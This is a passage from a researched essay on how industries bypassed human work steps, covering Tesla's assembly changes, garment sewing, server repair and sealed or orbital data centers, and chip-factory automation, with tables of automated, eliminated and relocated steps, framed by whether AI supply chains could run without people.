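| Relocated | Checking that a delivery matches an order, from accounts payable to the receiving dock |
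| New human steps | Entering orders and deliveries in the database; returning goods that nobody ordered; keeping suppliers' payment details correct; maintaining the system |

For everyday banking, compared with a branch before cash machines:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Counting out cash; checking balances; recording transactions |
| Simplified | Identifying the customer, where a card and code replaced a face and signature; depositing a check, where a photograph replaced handing it over |
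| Eliminated | Most trips to the branch, along with the counter work that depended on them |
| Relocated | Entering the details of each transaction, from tellers to customers |
| New human steps | Filling and repairing cash machines; building and securing the apps; answering customers' calls |

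## Car assembly and garment sewing, where hand work remains

Ford could eliminate invoices because it already had the information in them, but a car still needs seats and wiring, a shirt still needs sleeves, and a person or machine has to attach them. Engineers have removed a good deal of work from car factories by redesigning the car, and clothing companies have tried several alternatives to the sewing machine, but people still do most of the final assembly in both industries.

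### The robot and the fiberglass mats

Tesla planned to build the Model 3, its first mass-market car, in a factory where human workers would "all but vanish", according to MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's Next Broken Promise*. Production began in 2017 and fell far behind schedule. In April 2018 Elon Musk, the chief executive, admitted that excessive automation had been his mistake (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). He said Tesla had removed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work, according to Energy Voice.

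Musk gave his best-known example the next month, in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). Fiberglass mats went on top of each battery pack to keep noise out of the cabin, and Tesla had built a robot with a vision system to pick up the mats and glue them on. The mats were soft and fluffy, and the robot often misplaced them or failed to pick them up, which stopped the line. Musk eventually asked whether the car needed the mats. Tesla tested a car with and without them, found no difference in cabin noise, and got rid of the mats and the robot.

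Having a person place the mats would also have solved the problem, and Musk said it would have cost far less than the engineers who kept the robot running. But the robot's failures were expensive enough to draw attention to the mats, which were useless. If a person had placed them, the line would have kept moving, and perhaps nobody would have asked what they were for.

Musk gave another example that Tesla had not yet fixed everywhere. Every battery pack had an opening for a front motor, and on cars without one, the factory sealed the opening with a plate. Slate's *Elon Musk says a flufferbot caused the Model 3 delays* (2018) reports that the time to make a pack fell from seven hours to under 17 minutes within weeks. The call transcript gives 70 minutes, and the two numbers sound similar over the phone. Either would be a large gain, but Tesla had also made other changes to its battery lines,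 so the mats can explain only part of it.

Tesla (2018) told shareholders that it had cut back automation in portions of the battery module line, part of the system that moves materials, and two steps of general assembly. It called these changes temporary, and machines still fitted seats, wheels and instrument panels. The letter credits much of this to a simpler car, with one standard body frame where the Model S had more than 80. It also says the final assembly line had fewer than 50 steps, about 70 percent fewer than a conventional line, though that figure depends on what Tesla counts as a step.

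### Castings in place of welds

For the later Model Y, Tesla began making large sections of the underbody as single aluminum castings. Tesla's *Q1 2022 Update* (2022) reports that the Model 3's body structure has 171 pieces of metal, while that of the Model Y built in Austin, Texas, has two and more than 1,600 fewer welds.

Few redesigns have removed so many steps at once, but people had done hardly any of them. In *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, the social scientist Ulrich Jürgens points out that robots already did the welding that the castings replaced, at Tesla and at most other car makers. Similarly, from the 1990s onward Volkswagen bought larger presses that could stamp a whole side panel in one piece, which eliminated welding that robots had done. Jürgens mentions a report that castings cut the labor in a car to about ten hours, but if robots did the welding,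 the castings can't account for much of the reduction.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, has about half as many parts as the Model 3. Its body panels come out of the mold already colored, so it needs no paint shop, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Tesla's Cybercab rewrites the DfM rulebook*. In paint shops too, robots had already taken over most of the work, and people mainly prepared surfaces and checked the results. The car's chief engineer justified the change by its savings in space, energy, cost and emissions. Engineers tend to redesign whatever is expensive, which in a car plant is often the machinery.

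Castings also have drawbacks. S&P Global estimates that one large press can make 100,000 to 150,000 pieces a year, and switching it to a different part can take hours or days, so castings suit a company with few models. Kelley Blue Book notes that minor damage can require replacing a third of the car's structure, and that insurers have written off many Teslas after light damage. Tesla gave up its plan to cast the entire underbody in one piece, and Collision Repair Mag's *Gigacasting Glitches* reports that the company is staying with two castings and a separate midsection.

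### How much assembly people still do

In final assembly, workers fit the seats, wiring, glass, trim and other parts to a painted car body. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?* quotes an estimate by Werner Geiger, a consultant, that machines do 20 to 35 percent of this work in Western Europe. At BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, people do all of the final assembly. At a new Volvo plant in South Carolina, robots outnumbered workers 300 to 200 in the first of three buildings, but people still did much of the final assembly (WYSU, 2019).

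The contrast between assembly and the rest of the factory is at least thirty years old. Jürgens gives the share of production steps that machines did:

| | Body shop | Paint shop | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese car makers, 1993 (their most automated lines) | 91% | 51% | 10% |
| Volkswagen, Wolfsburg, 1991 | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Average American plant, 1989 | 94% | 59% | 1.5% |

The automated share of assembly at Wolfsburg then stayed at around 30 percent. Such figures usually leave out maintenance, inspection and the supply of parts, so they understate how much human labor a plant needs. Teslarati, citing Reuters, quotes a Volkswagen manager who was planning a new factory as calling assembly "still 90% manual work". This seems to conflict with the Wolfsburg figure, unless he was talking about Volkswagen's plants in general or counting hours instead of steps. The jobs at Wolfsburg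 also changed little, with manual workers making up 73 percent of the assembly shop's staff in 1978 and 69 percent in 2015.

Evidence about Tesla's own assembly work in 2026 is mostly indirect. Tesla builds large sections of the Cybercab side by side instead of sending one body down a long line, which it calls an unboxed process. Tesla claims this halves the size of the line (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla shares first video of Cybercab's unboxed manufacturing process*), but a line half the size doesn't necessarily need half as many people. Tesla has also advertised for technicians to align the Cybercab's body panels and adjust the gaps between them (Teslarati, *Tesla hiring Body Fit Technicians for Cybercab’s end of line*).

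Tesla is also developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, which could eventually take over steps now done by hand without the steps being redesigned. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said he expected useful robots at scale around the end of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). What happened with the Model 3 is a reason for some caution about that date.

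### Why automation stalled at final assembly

Car makers have tried hard to automate assembly. In the early 1980s Volkswagen agreed with its union to raise the automated share of assembly to 25 percent in Hall 54, where it built the Golf. Most cars passed through long rows of linked machines, while people built special versions on a separate line. The machines often broke down, and they could not handle the new models and options, which Volkswagen added faster than the planners had expected. The company abandoned the concept in 1997. Toyota automated assembly at its Tahara plant, judged it a failure and dismantled it. The assembly hall that Toyota unveiled at its Takaoka plant in 2018 has one robot.

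Jürgens puts most of the blame on product variety. Fixed machines work well when every car is the same, but each new option can change which part goes on and where. People adapt to these changes fairly easily. At Ford, making an engine took 16 hours of labor per car in 1926 and 4.3 hours in 2008, while body work and assembly fell only from 33 hours to 24.3. Cars became far more complicated over that period, so workers got more done per hour than these numbers suggest. As with the washing machine, some of the saved labor went into a better product.

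A failed automated station can also hold up large parts of the line and the people who work there, Geiger says, whereas a worker who drops a screw just picks up another.

Some parts are also hard to handle. Pedro Pacheco, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that in most cases only people can install the wiring harness and the cabin interior. A harness is a limp bundle of cables that changes shape when someone lifts it. Tesla reduced the problem by giving the Model 3 a harness with half the mass of an average car's. According to Assembly Magazine, Audi tried to automate harness assembly in a three-year project that ended around the start of 2026.

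For other tasks the obstacle is money. Pacheco says that many Western European plants already have more capacity than they need, so their owners see little reason to buy more robots, while Chinese and newer car makers are automating much more readily. Gartner expects at least one company to have a fully automated assembly line before 2030. Pacheco adds that a company can get close to full automation only if it designs the car so that robots can assemble it.

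### What the sewing machine leaves to people

Clothing factories face the problem of the wiring harness at nearly every step, because all their materials are limp. A person sewing by hand pushes the whole needle through the cloth, lets go of it and pulls it out on the other side. The sewing machine removed the need to let go of the needle and catch it again in the mid-nineteenth century. Its needle has the eye near the point and dips only partway through the cloth, where the machine locks the thread around a second thread underneath.

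That left people to handle the cloth. The operator peels one piece off a stack of pieces that cling together, lines up its edge with another's, and guides both under the needle. The top of a shirt sleeve is often slightly longer than its armhole, so she works in the extra cloth a little at a time. A car door keeps its shape, so a robot can be given its position in advance, but cotton stretches, buckles when pushed and lands differently each time.

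Factories have automated some steps in which the cloth lies flat. Computer-guided cutters slice many layers at once, and special machines sew buttonholes and attach pockets. In template sewing, a machine sews along slots in plastic sheets that hold the pieces in place. The template is an envelope in Floridi's sense, but a worker still has to clamp the pieces into it.

Laundry-folding robots show that machines are getting much better at handling cloth, but sewing demands more precision than folding. An error of two inches barely spoils a folded shirt. The same error in sewing would make the needle miss the second piece of cloth, because a seam usually has less than half an inch to spare. SoftWear Automation, a company in Atlanta, uses cameras to follow the cloth and correct its position during sewing. It started with flat products such as bath mats, which don't have the hardest shapes to sew.

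### Stiff cloth, knitted garments and bonded seams

Stiffening the cloth makes it easier for robots to handle. In 2016 the inventor Jonathan Zornow showed a T-shirt that an ordinary industrial robot had sewn. He had soaked the pieces in a water-soluble polymer so they behaved like thin sheets of plastic, then washed the polymer out after sewing. A factory using this method would have to stiffen, dry and later wash every garment. That is less of a drawback for jeans, which often go through a factory wash anyway. Zornow's company, Sewbo, later joined a project on jeans with Siemens and Levi's. Stiffening has not spread much beyond such trials, and almost none of the world's clothing is made this way.

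The stiffness has to be temporary because people pay for cloth that is soft and hangs well. Canneries, by contrast, accepted a firmer tomato because they were going to crush it.

Knitting machines can avoid most seams by making the cloth in the shape of the garment. In 1995 the Japanese company Shima Seiki introduced a machine that knits the body and sleeves of a sweater as three tubes and joins them as it goes, which eliminates the cutting and nearly all the sewing. But a sweater can take half an hour or more, and the method does not work for woven cloth, which includes denim and most shirt fabric. Even T-shirts, which are knitted, are usually cut from long rolls of cloth because that is much faster. Whole-garment machines therefore make only a minority of sweaters. Machines knit nearly all socks and tights to shape, since each is little more than a tube.

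Bonding replaces the thread with glue or melted fiber. An ultrasonic welder melts synthetic cloth along a line and presses the layers together. Cotton does not melt, so it needs an adhesive film, which can make the seam stiff. Bonded seams are common in sports clothes and smooth underwear but rare in ordinary shirts and trousers. Even where bonding is used, a person still has to lay one edge of the cloth on the other, which is harder to automate than the stitching that bonding replaces.

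Disposable face masks are an exception. Machines fold a continuous sheet of synthetic material, weld the edges and attach the ear loops with hardly any hand work. Automation is easier here because makers could choose the material freely, the mask is nearly flat, and one design can stay in production for months.

Exact shares for these methods are hard to give, partly because trade statistics separate knitted from woven clothes but don't record how the pieces were joined. But outside socks, tights and disposable products, people at sewing machines still make most of the world's clothes. The International Labour Organization put the garment workforce of Asia and the Pacific at about 65 million in 2019, though many of those workers do not sew.

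### Why cheap labor stops redesign

Bangladesh set its minimum wage for garment workers at 12,500 taka a month in 2023, then about $110. Suppose a sewing robot cost $100,000 and lasted five years. It would have to replace about fifteen workers on that wage to pay for itself, not counting electricity or repairs. The same robot could pay for itself by replacing a single worker in the United States.

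American clothing companies seldom had to make that choice at home. When the bracero program ended, tomato growers bought harvesters because they could not easily move their fields. Clothing companies were able to send cut cloth, and later whole orders, to countries with lower wages. American clothing factories employed well over a million people in the early 1970s and employ fewer than 100,000 now. Most of this decline came from moving production abroad, and workers still guide the cloth by hand as they sew.

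Changing fashions add to the cost of redesigning the process. A machine that attaches one kind of pocket pays for itself if the pocket stays in production for years, but many garments are made for only one season. A sewing operator can learn a new style in days, so her factory can take an order for a few thousand shirts and then make something else.

Uniforms for the American armed forces offer a rough test of how much low wages abroad explain why people still sew clothes by hand. The law generally requires the military to buy clothing made in the United States, and people still sew it, so automation is evidently hard as well as unprofitable. The test has limits. Federal prisoners sew some of the uniforms for very low pay, and the military decides the fabric and the design, so the maker has little room to change either. The market is also small compared with the cost of developing a robot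 that could sew a whole uniform. Still, the Pentagon's research agency thought the problem worth solving and paid for some of SoftWear's early work.

### Steps nobody could remove and steps nobody had reason to

One way to tell the two apart is to look for a factory that has already removed the step. Some car plants use machines to fit seats, wheels and windows. If a similar plant does this by hand, its owner has probably decided that the machines aren't worth buying. BMW could presumably have bought them for its Debrecen plant. Similarly, a Bangladeshi factory where workers attach pockets without a pocket machine could presumably have bought one.

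Volkswagen and Toyota, by contrast, spent heavily on automating assembly and failed, so the work really was too hard to automate with the cars and machines of that time. Installing a wiring harness and sewing a sleeve into a woven shirt still seem too hard to automate. Better robots could change that, as they have begun to do with folding clothes.

The Model 3 mats didn't fit either group until somebody tested the car without them and showed that Tesla had been trying to automate a step it could have eliminated at any time. Factories may have many more such steps, but they have little reason to look for them while a person does the work cheaply and reliably. The same is true of the industries that supply AI.

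For Tesla's cars, compared with a conventional car plant, the tally is:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Fitting seats, wheels and instrument panels; joining the battery and drive unit to the body |
| Simplified | Installing the wiring, with a lighter harness; building the body, with one standard frame |
| Eliminated | Placing the fiberglass mats; many underbody welds, which robots did; painting the Cybercab |
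| Relocated | None of the steps described here |
| New human steps | Maintaining robots and casting presses; changing the presses' tooling |

For most woven clothes, compared with cutting and sewing by hand:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Cutting the cloth; in some factories, making buttonholes and attaching pockets |
| Simplified | Passing a needle through the cloth, which gave way to the machine's locked stitch |
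| Eliminated | Almost none; whole-garment knitting eliminates most seams, but only in knitwear |
| Relocated | Most sewing, from high-wage to low-wage countries |
| New human steps | Threading and repairing the machines; loading templates |

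## Data centers and chip factories

AI systems run on servers in data centers, and the chips in those servers come from some of the most expensive factories ever built. People still repair the servers and maintain the factories' machines. Data center operators have avoided repair work mainly by leaving broken equipment unrepaired. In chip factories, engineers have eliminated the need for people to carry silicon around, but the remaining jobs are among the hardest to replace.

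### Why server repair is hard for robots

*Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2 percent of the servers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, are waiting for repair at any time. Server repairs take up about half of the working hours of Azure's data center technicians.

Much of the rest goes on the network. Many of the cables between racks are optical fibers, and each end plugs into a *transceiver*, a small device that converts light into electrical signals and back. When a link fails, a technician usually starts by *reseating* the transceiver, which means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This restarts the device and can improve the electrical contact. If the link keeps failing, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber, then replaces them, and finally replaces the network card or switch.

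Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, explain why reseating a transceiver is hard for a machine. Cables hang so densely in front of the sockets that they hide the transceivers, and even people struggle to get a finger in. Large data centers use dozens of transceiver designs, which have standard electrical contacts but differ in the shape, color and stiffness of the part that a person grips. Pushing a neighboring cable aside can also make that link lose data, so a clumsy repair can cause new faults.

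Cleaning is even harder. A cable may contain eight or more fibers, and the technician has to inspect each one, because a speck of dirt can make a link fail on and off for weeks. To replace a long cable, someone has to thread a new one through the channels beside and above the racks.

The Microsoft researchers built a robot with a thin gripper that slides between the cables and grasps only the transceiver. A second machine separates the transceiver from its cable, then cleans and inspects both. It checks eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, but calls for human help when it can't clean a part. The team had not tried to automate laying new cable.

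Hong and colleagues doubt that humanoid robots suit this work, because human hands are already poorly suited to crowded racks. They prefer small specialized robots and hardware with fewer variations. Manufacturers have already eliminated cleaning on many shorter links by permanently attaching the transceivers to the cable. Robots have improved much since 2024, as the laundry robots show, and Microsoft has continued to work on handling transceivers among tangled cables. Outside the data center, field technicians still repair broken fiber and replace modules in large optical networks, according to *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026).

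### Leaving broken parts in place

Data centers can avoid the repair by keeping the server running with the failed part. Cloud companies normally take a server out of service when any part fails, until a technician replaces it. But a typical server has at least 24 memory modules, six solid-state drives and six fans, and it can usually run without one of them.

Lyu and colleagues built a system, also called Hyrax, that takes advantage of this. When software finds a fault, Hyrax identifies the faulty part, switches it off, tests the server and returns it to service with slightly less capacity. The server then runs smaller jobs that don't need its full performance. Hyrax switches off at most two parts of each kind before it requests a technician.

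Microsoft had used Hyrax for only a few months on some of its servers, so the researchers simulated 66 groups of servers over six years. In the simulation, repairs fell by 50 to 60 percent with no loss of available computing. They estimate that technicians would spend about 48 percent less time on server repairs. Since those repairs are half of the technicians' work, this would save about a quarter of their hours. Power, cooling and network maintenance would continue as before.

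Technicians also cause some of the failures they have to fix, by knocking cables and disturbing nearby machines during repairs. Fewer repair visits should therefore mean fewer failures, although the simulation was not designed to measure this.

AI servers are a harder case than the general-purpose servers in the simulation. Hong and colleagues note that one failed link or memory module can disable a significant fraction of an AI cluster, because the chips work together on a single job. A spare for every link would be too expensive and use too much power. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Operators keep some whole servers idle and, after a fault, restart the job on those from a saved copy. The broken server stays in place, but the stock of spares shrinks until somebody replenishes it.

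### Project Natick

Microsoft tested a data center that nobody could enter. On June 1, 2018, its Project Natick team lowered a steel vessel about the size of a shipping container 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. According to Microsoft, the vessel held 864 servers in dry nitrogen and drew 240 kilowatts from the local grid. The team raised it on July 9, 2020.

DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 underwater servers failed in 25 months and eight days (0.7 percent), while eight of 135 comparable servers failed in an ordinary data center on land (5.9 percent). BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* reports eight underwater failures, but six fits better with Microsoft's statement that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land.

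Fourteen failures are too few to establish the ratio precisely. A standard calculation from DCD's figures puts the true advantage between about three and 24 times. Even the low end is a large improvement, but its cause is uncertain because the test changed several conditions at once. The team suspected the nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the absence of people bumping into things. The steady temperature may also have helped.

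The lower failure rate makes it practical to leave broken servers unrepaired. If failures continued at the same pace for five years, the vessel would lose under 2 percent of its servers, while the group on land would lose about 14 percent. Lyu and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that after six to ten years without repairs, the lost capacity would cost more than most new data center designs save. This may be because their failure data come from ordinary buildings, where servers are exposed to air and technicians work around them.

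In 2024 Microsoft told DCD that Natick was no longer active. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data centers, said the project had worked and her team would apply what it had learned elsewhere. She did not fully explain why it ended. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* cites the difficulty of servicing machines under water, but this is an outsider's view. When DCD asked Walsh about data centers without people, she said Microsoft still needed people and was looking at robots mainly because new servers were so heavy.

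The vessel also used only 240 kilowatts, enough for about two racks of the AI servers that Nvidia introduced in 2024. Natick did not test whether such hot, densely packed machines would last as well in a sealed container.

### Data centers in orbit

Satellites are even harder for technicians to reach, and several companies now want to put AI chips on them. Most of this work is at an early stage. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a prototype for its Project Suncatcher with four of its AI chips on board, to see how they withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The experiments will last a year, according to *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Google has since ordered a much larger rocket from Blue Origin to launch more satellites (Jewett, 2026,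 *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

SpaceX has the largest plans for orbital data centers. In late November, the US government authorized it to launch up to a million data center satellites (Digital Journal, 2026, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*). Days later, Nvidia announced a computing platform for them (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*), but a working fleet is still a long way off.

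The simplest way to maintain a fleet of orbiting data centers is to replace whole satellites. SpaceX does this with its Starlink internet satellites, which last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere. If it kept a million data center satellites in orbit and each lasted five years, it would have to build and launch 200,000 a year, or nearly 550 a day.

The alternative is to repair them with robots. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, models a one-megawatt cluster with no crew. He argues that its designers would have to abandon the ordinary server rack, which is built for gravity, air cooling and human technicians. The computers would come in about 200 cartridges, with rigid connectors that join when a cartridge slides into its bay. A robot like those that fetch tapes in data archives could then swap the cartridges.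 It would not have to push aside loose cables or grip odd-shaped plugs. A data center on Earth could use much of this design.

The cluster in Turyshev's model needs 393 to 419 replacement operations a year, but only about 70 deal with failures or worn-out parts. The rest are planned, and many are upgrades to newer technology. An operator willing to keep old chips could therefore skip much of the work, although some planned replacements also prevent failures.

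Robots in space have never worked at close to this rate. Dextre, the robot that replaces batteries and cameras outside the International Space Station, relies on operators on the ground. Reliability also becomes a bigger problem as the cluster grows. A system that completes 99 percent of its operations leaves about four unfinished each year in a one-megawatt cluster, but about 4,000 in a one-gigawatt cluster. In Turyshev's rough cost cases, occasional visits by people become worthwhile at tens of megawatts, and dedicated staff at several hundred megawatts or more. He does not present these cases as forecasts, but they suggest that a design could work without technicians at a small scale and need them again at a large one.

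### What sealed data centers leave out

None of these designs repairs failed chips, so somebody still has to make new ones. Microsoft planned to raise each undersea vessel about every five years and fill it with new computers. Raising the Orkney vessel took a full day and required a barge, winches and unusually calm seas. A crew then unbolted the end and slid out the racks. Turyshev's orbital cluster would need about 6.6 tonnes of new hardware and supplies a year for each megawatt.

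Sealing the machines changes how quickly AI would run into trouble without people. Natick's servers ran for two years with nobody touching them, so broken servers alone might not stop an AI for a long time. But the vessel took its power from a grid that people maintained, and on land the cooling system and power supply would probably fail well before most of the servers did. A satellite makes its own electricity, so it doesn't need a grid, but people on the ground still maintain its software and keep it away from other objects, and it will eventually wear out. By Cotra's definition, AI is self-sufficient only if it can also make the replacements, which requires chip factories.

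### How chip factories stopped carrying wafers by hand

Machines build hundreds of chips at once on a *wafer*, a thin disk of silicon. They add layers of material, use light to print patterns on the layers, and etch parts away. A wafer of advanced chips goes through more than a thousand of these operations over about three months and returns many times to the same kinds of machine.

Until the 1990s, people did most of the carrying of wafers between machines in chip factories. Operators in hooded suits moved boxes of up to 25 wafers, loaded them into each machine and selected the right program. They had to avoid jolts, mix-ups and above all dirt, because one speck in the wrong place can ruin a chip. Factories therefore filtered the air of the whole room, but the main source of dirt was the people working in it, who constantly shed skin and fibers.

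A robot that copied the operator would have needed to move around a crowded room, pick up a fragile box and place it accurately on many different machines. Some factories used carts with robot arms, and some older ones still do because their ceilings and machines were not designed for anything else. The industry mostly redesigned the box and the building instead.

Engineers at Hewlett-Packard developed a sealed wafer box in the early 1980s. The modern version is a plastic pod with a door in the front. The pod docks against a port on the machine. The port opens the door into a small, very clean chamber, where a simple arm takes out one wafer at a time. Since the wafers are never exposed to the room's air, the factory only has to keep the pods and chambers extremely clean, and the room can be somewhat dirtier.

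Small vehicles carry the pods along ceiling rails. A vehicle stops above a machine, lowers a gripper on belts, grips a knob on top of the pod and lifts the pod straight up. Software chooses the next machine and loads the program for that batch. The vehicle doesn't have to recognize objects or find its way around people, because every pod has the same shape and every port is in a known position.

Like the shipping container, the wafer pod needed an industry-wide agreement. Chipmakers and their suppliers settled the dimensions of the pods and ports before factories moved to 300-millimeter wafers around 2000. The larger wafers gave them a strong reason to agree, because a full pod weighs about eight kilograms, too much for someone to lift all day. A pod of advanced wafers can also be worth several hundred thousand dollars. Sealed pods had existed for almost twenty years by then, but they and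 the ceiling rails became standard only with the new generation of factories.

### What people still do in a chip plant

A modern chip factory employs a lot of people, even though it can look almost empty. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said its first three plants in Arizona would create about 6,000 jobs, or about 2,000 per plant. About 3,000 people worked at the site in 2025, when one plant was in production and others were under construction. These figures understate the labor because they leave out many of the service engineers whom equipment makers send to customers' factories.

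Few of these people handle wafers. Their work includes:

- **Maintenance.** Etching machines erode their own parts and coat their inner walls with residue. Technicians open the chamber, clean it, replace worn parts, seal it, check for leaks and run test wafers before production resumes.
- **Tuning.** Process engineers set temperatures, gas flows and times for each operation, and adjust them when a machine drifts or two supposedly identical machines give different results.
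- **Diagnosing poor yields.** *Yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. When it falls, engineers have to work out which of a thousand operations caused the damage.
- **Installation and supply.** People install and connect new machines, and keep the water, gases, chemicals and power flowing.

Redesign has also reduced some of the human work in chip factories. Many machines now clean themselves with reactive gas between wafers, so technicians open them less often. Lam Research, which makes etching machines, said in 2019 that some of them had run for a year between manual cleanings, helped by a mechanism that replaces a worn ring without anyone opening the chamber. In 2024 it introduced a robot arm on a cart for precise maintenance tasks, but a technician still has to supervise it. Software also uses measurements of finished wafers to make small corrections to the settings for the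 next batch. This works for familiar kinds of drift, but engineers still have to handle unfamiliar faults.

This list fits Lee's guess, in Cotra and Lee's interview, that factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines. He doubts that replacing those people would be hugely profitable unless it made the factory run much faster. The Arizona figures support him on wages. TSMC put the cost of the three plants at more than $65 billion, or more than $6.5 billion a year over ten years. If each of the 6,000 employees cost $150,000 a year, the whole staff would cost $0.9 billion a year. An owner would not risk an expensive stoppage to save a small part of the staff cost.

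Cotra has a different incentive in mind, which is to produce more chips. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and new factories outside Taiwan struggle to find trained staff. A company that could run a plant with fewer specialists could build more plants, and the extra chips would be worth far more than the wages saved. So the motive to remove these steps is probably stronger now than when the only gain was a smaller payroll.

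### Why the remaining work depends on tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Chip factories have a lot of it, mostly in the jobs that people still do. Engineers can automate a task once they can describe it completely. Moving a pod of wafers is the same task every time, so factories automated it early. People still do the work in which the problem is new, or in which an experienced worker notices that something is wrong before being able to say why.

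Learning is also slow. An engineer who changes an early operation may wait weeks to find out whether the finished chips improved, and by then other things have changed too. Every few years a new generation of chips brings new materials and machines, and some of the old experience stops being useful.

Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Lee admits that he doesn't know the industry well, but his thought experiment shows why headcount can be misleading. A factory that went from 4,000 people to 2,000 by no longer needing people to carry wafers would still depend on specialists almost as much as before.

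Samsung buys the same lithography machines as TSMC and spends heavily on research, yet has had much lower yields on advanced chips. *The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, attributes the gap to TSMC's decades of unwritten experience. That experience is probably part of the explanation, but the companies don't publish comparable yields. Samsung also switched to a new kind of transistor in its 3-nanometer generation while TSMC kept the old one, so they were not attempting the same task.

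TSMC's move to Arizona is a better test because the company was copying its own process. It sent American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training, and in 2024 about half of its 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. That year the head of its American business said early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. So a company can transfer the knowledge to a new place within a few years, at least when it also sends people who have it.

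Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel developed each process in one factory and then reproduced everything that might affect the result in the others, down to the length of pipes. Engineers could therefore transfer a process without working out which details mattered. This bypasses some of the tacit knowledge needed to start a second factory, but people still have to make the first one work and find the cause when a copy goes wrong. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether AI could learn to do that.

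For repairs in a sealed or orbital data center, compared with one that technicians can enter, the tally is:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Detecting faults and moving work to other servers |
| Simplified | Swapping parts among loose cables, which gives way to sliding cartridges in and out, so far only in designs for orbit |
| Eliminated | Most repairs to individual servers, which stay broken until the whole unit comes out of service |
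| Relocated | Installing replacement servers, from the data center floor to a shore base or factory |
| New human steps | Sealing, sinking and raising vessels; building and launching satellites; making the extra hardware that serves as spares |

For a modern chip factory, compared with one where operators carried the wafers:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Choosing the next machine and program; small corrections to settings |
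| Simplified | Carrying and loading wafers, which gave way to lifting standard pods between fixed ports; some cleaning of chambers, which gave way to reactive gas |
| Eliminated | Keeping the air of the whole room as clean as the wafers need |
| Relocated | Some maintenance, to the equipment makers' engineers |
| New human steps | Maintaining the rails, vehicles, pods and ports; maintaining the software that directs them |

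## How often bypassing happens and how long it takes

Sealed wafer boxes took almost twenty years to become standard in chipmaking. The shipping container took about as long to displace loose cargo in American ports, but tomato growers replaced most of their pickers within five years of buying the first harvesters. The table compares these and other redesigns. A design counts as dominant once it handles more than half of the work. The dates for containers and washing machines are estimates.

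| Case | What was redesigned | Years from first use to dominance | What had to change together | Residual human steps | Steps relocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping container | The package | 15–20, from 1956 | Ships, cranes, ports, box sizes, union contracts | Lashing, handling twistlocks, running cranes | Packing, to factories and consolidators |
| Automatic washing machine | The way of removing dirt | About 25, from 1938 | Plumbing, electricity, detergents, fabrics | Sorting, loading, most folding | Washing, from commercial laundries to homes |
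| Tomato harvester | The plant | 5, from 1961 | Plants, machines, fields, canneries | Sorting, driving, repairs | Some sorting, to canneries |
| Ford's invoices | The paperwork | A few, at Ford only | Databases, receiving docks, suppliers' accounts | Entering orders and deliveries | Checking deliveries, to the dock |
| Phone banking | The trip to the branch | 12–15 for teller jobs to fall by 30–50 percent | Phones, networks, laws on signatures and checks | Answering calls, filling cash machines | Entering transactions, to customers |
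| Sealed wafer pods | The box and the building | Almost 20, from the early 1980s | Pods, ports, ceiling rails, wafer size | Maintenance, tuning, diagnosis | Some maintenance, to equipment makers |
| Electric motors in factories | The power supply, then the layout | 36, from 1883 | Machine tools, power stations, buildings | Running most of the machines | Generating power, to utilities |
| Whole-garment knitting | The joining of pieces | Not dominant after 31 | Machines and garment designs | Tending the machines | None |
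| Undersea data center | Repair | Never; Microsoft ended the project | Vessel, cooling, spare servers | Sealing, raising and refilling the vessel | Installing servers, to a shore base |

These intervals depend heavily on the starting point chosen. Hanna had been breeding tomatoes for about twenty years before growers bought a harvester, so the whole project took about twenty-five years and only the last part was fast. Changes inside a single company could be much quicker. Tesla dropped the fiberglass mats soon after a test showed that they did nothing, because nobody outside Tesla had to agree. Redesigns usually took well over a decade when ports, suppliers or lawmakers also had to change.

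The table is also a biased sample, since most of these cases are well known because they worked. The last two rows are disappointments, which reduces the bias a little, and there were others, such as the lettuce and asparagus harvesters that growers never adopted. Steps that nobody ever tried to redesign may be the most common kind, but they usually leave no record, not even the prototype that a failed design leaves. Estimating how often bypassing happens would require a list of steps drawn up before anyone knew the outcome.

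### What became of the occupations of 1950

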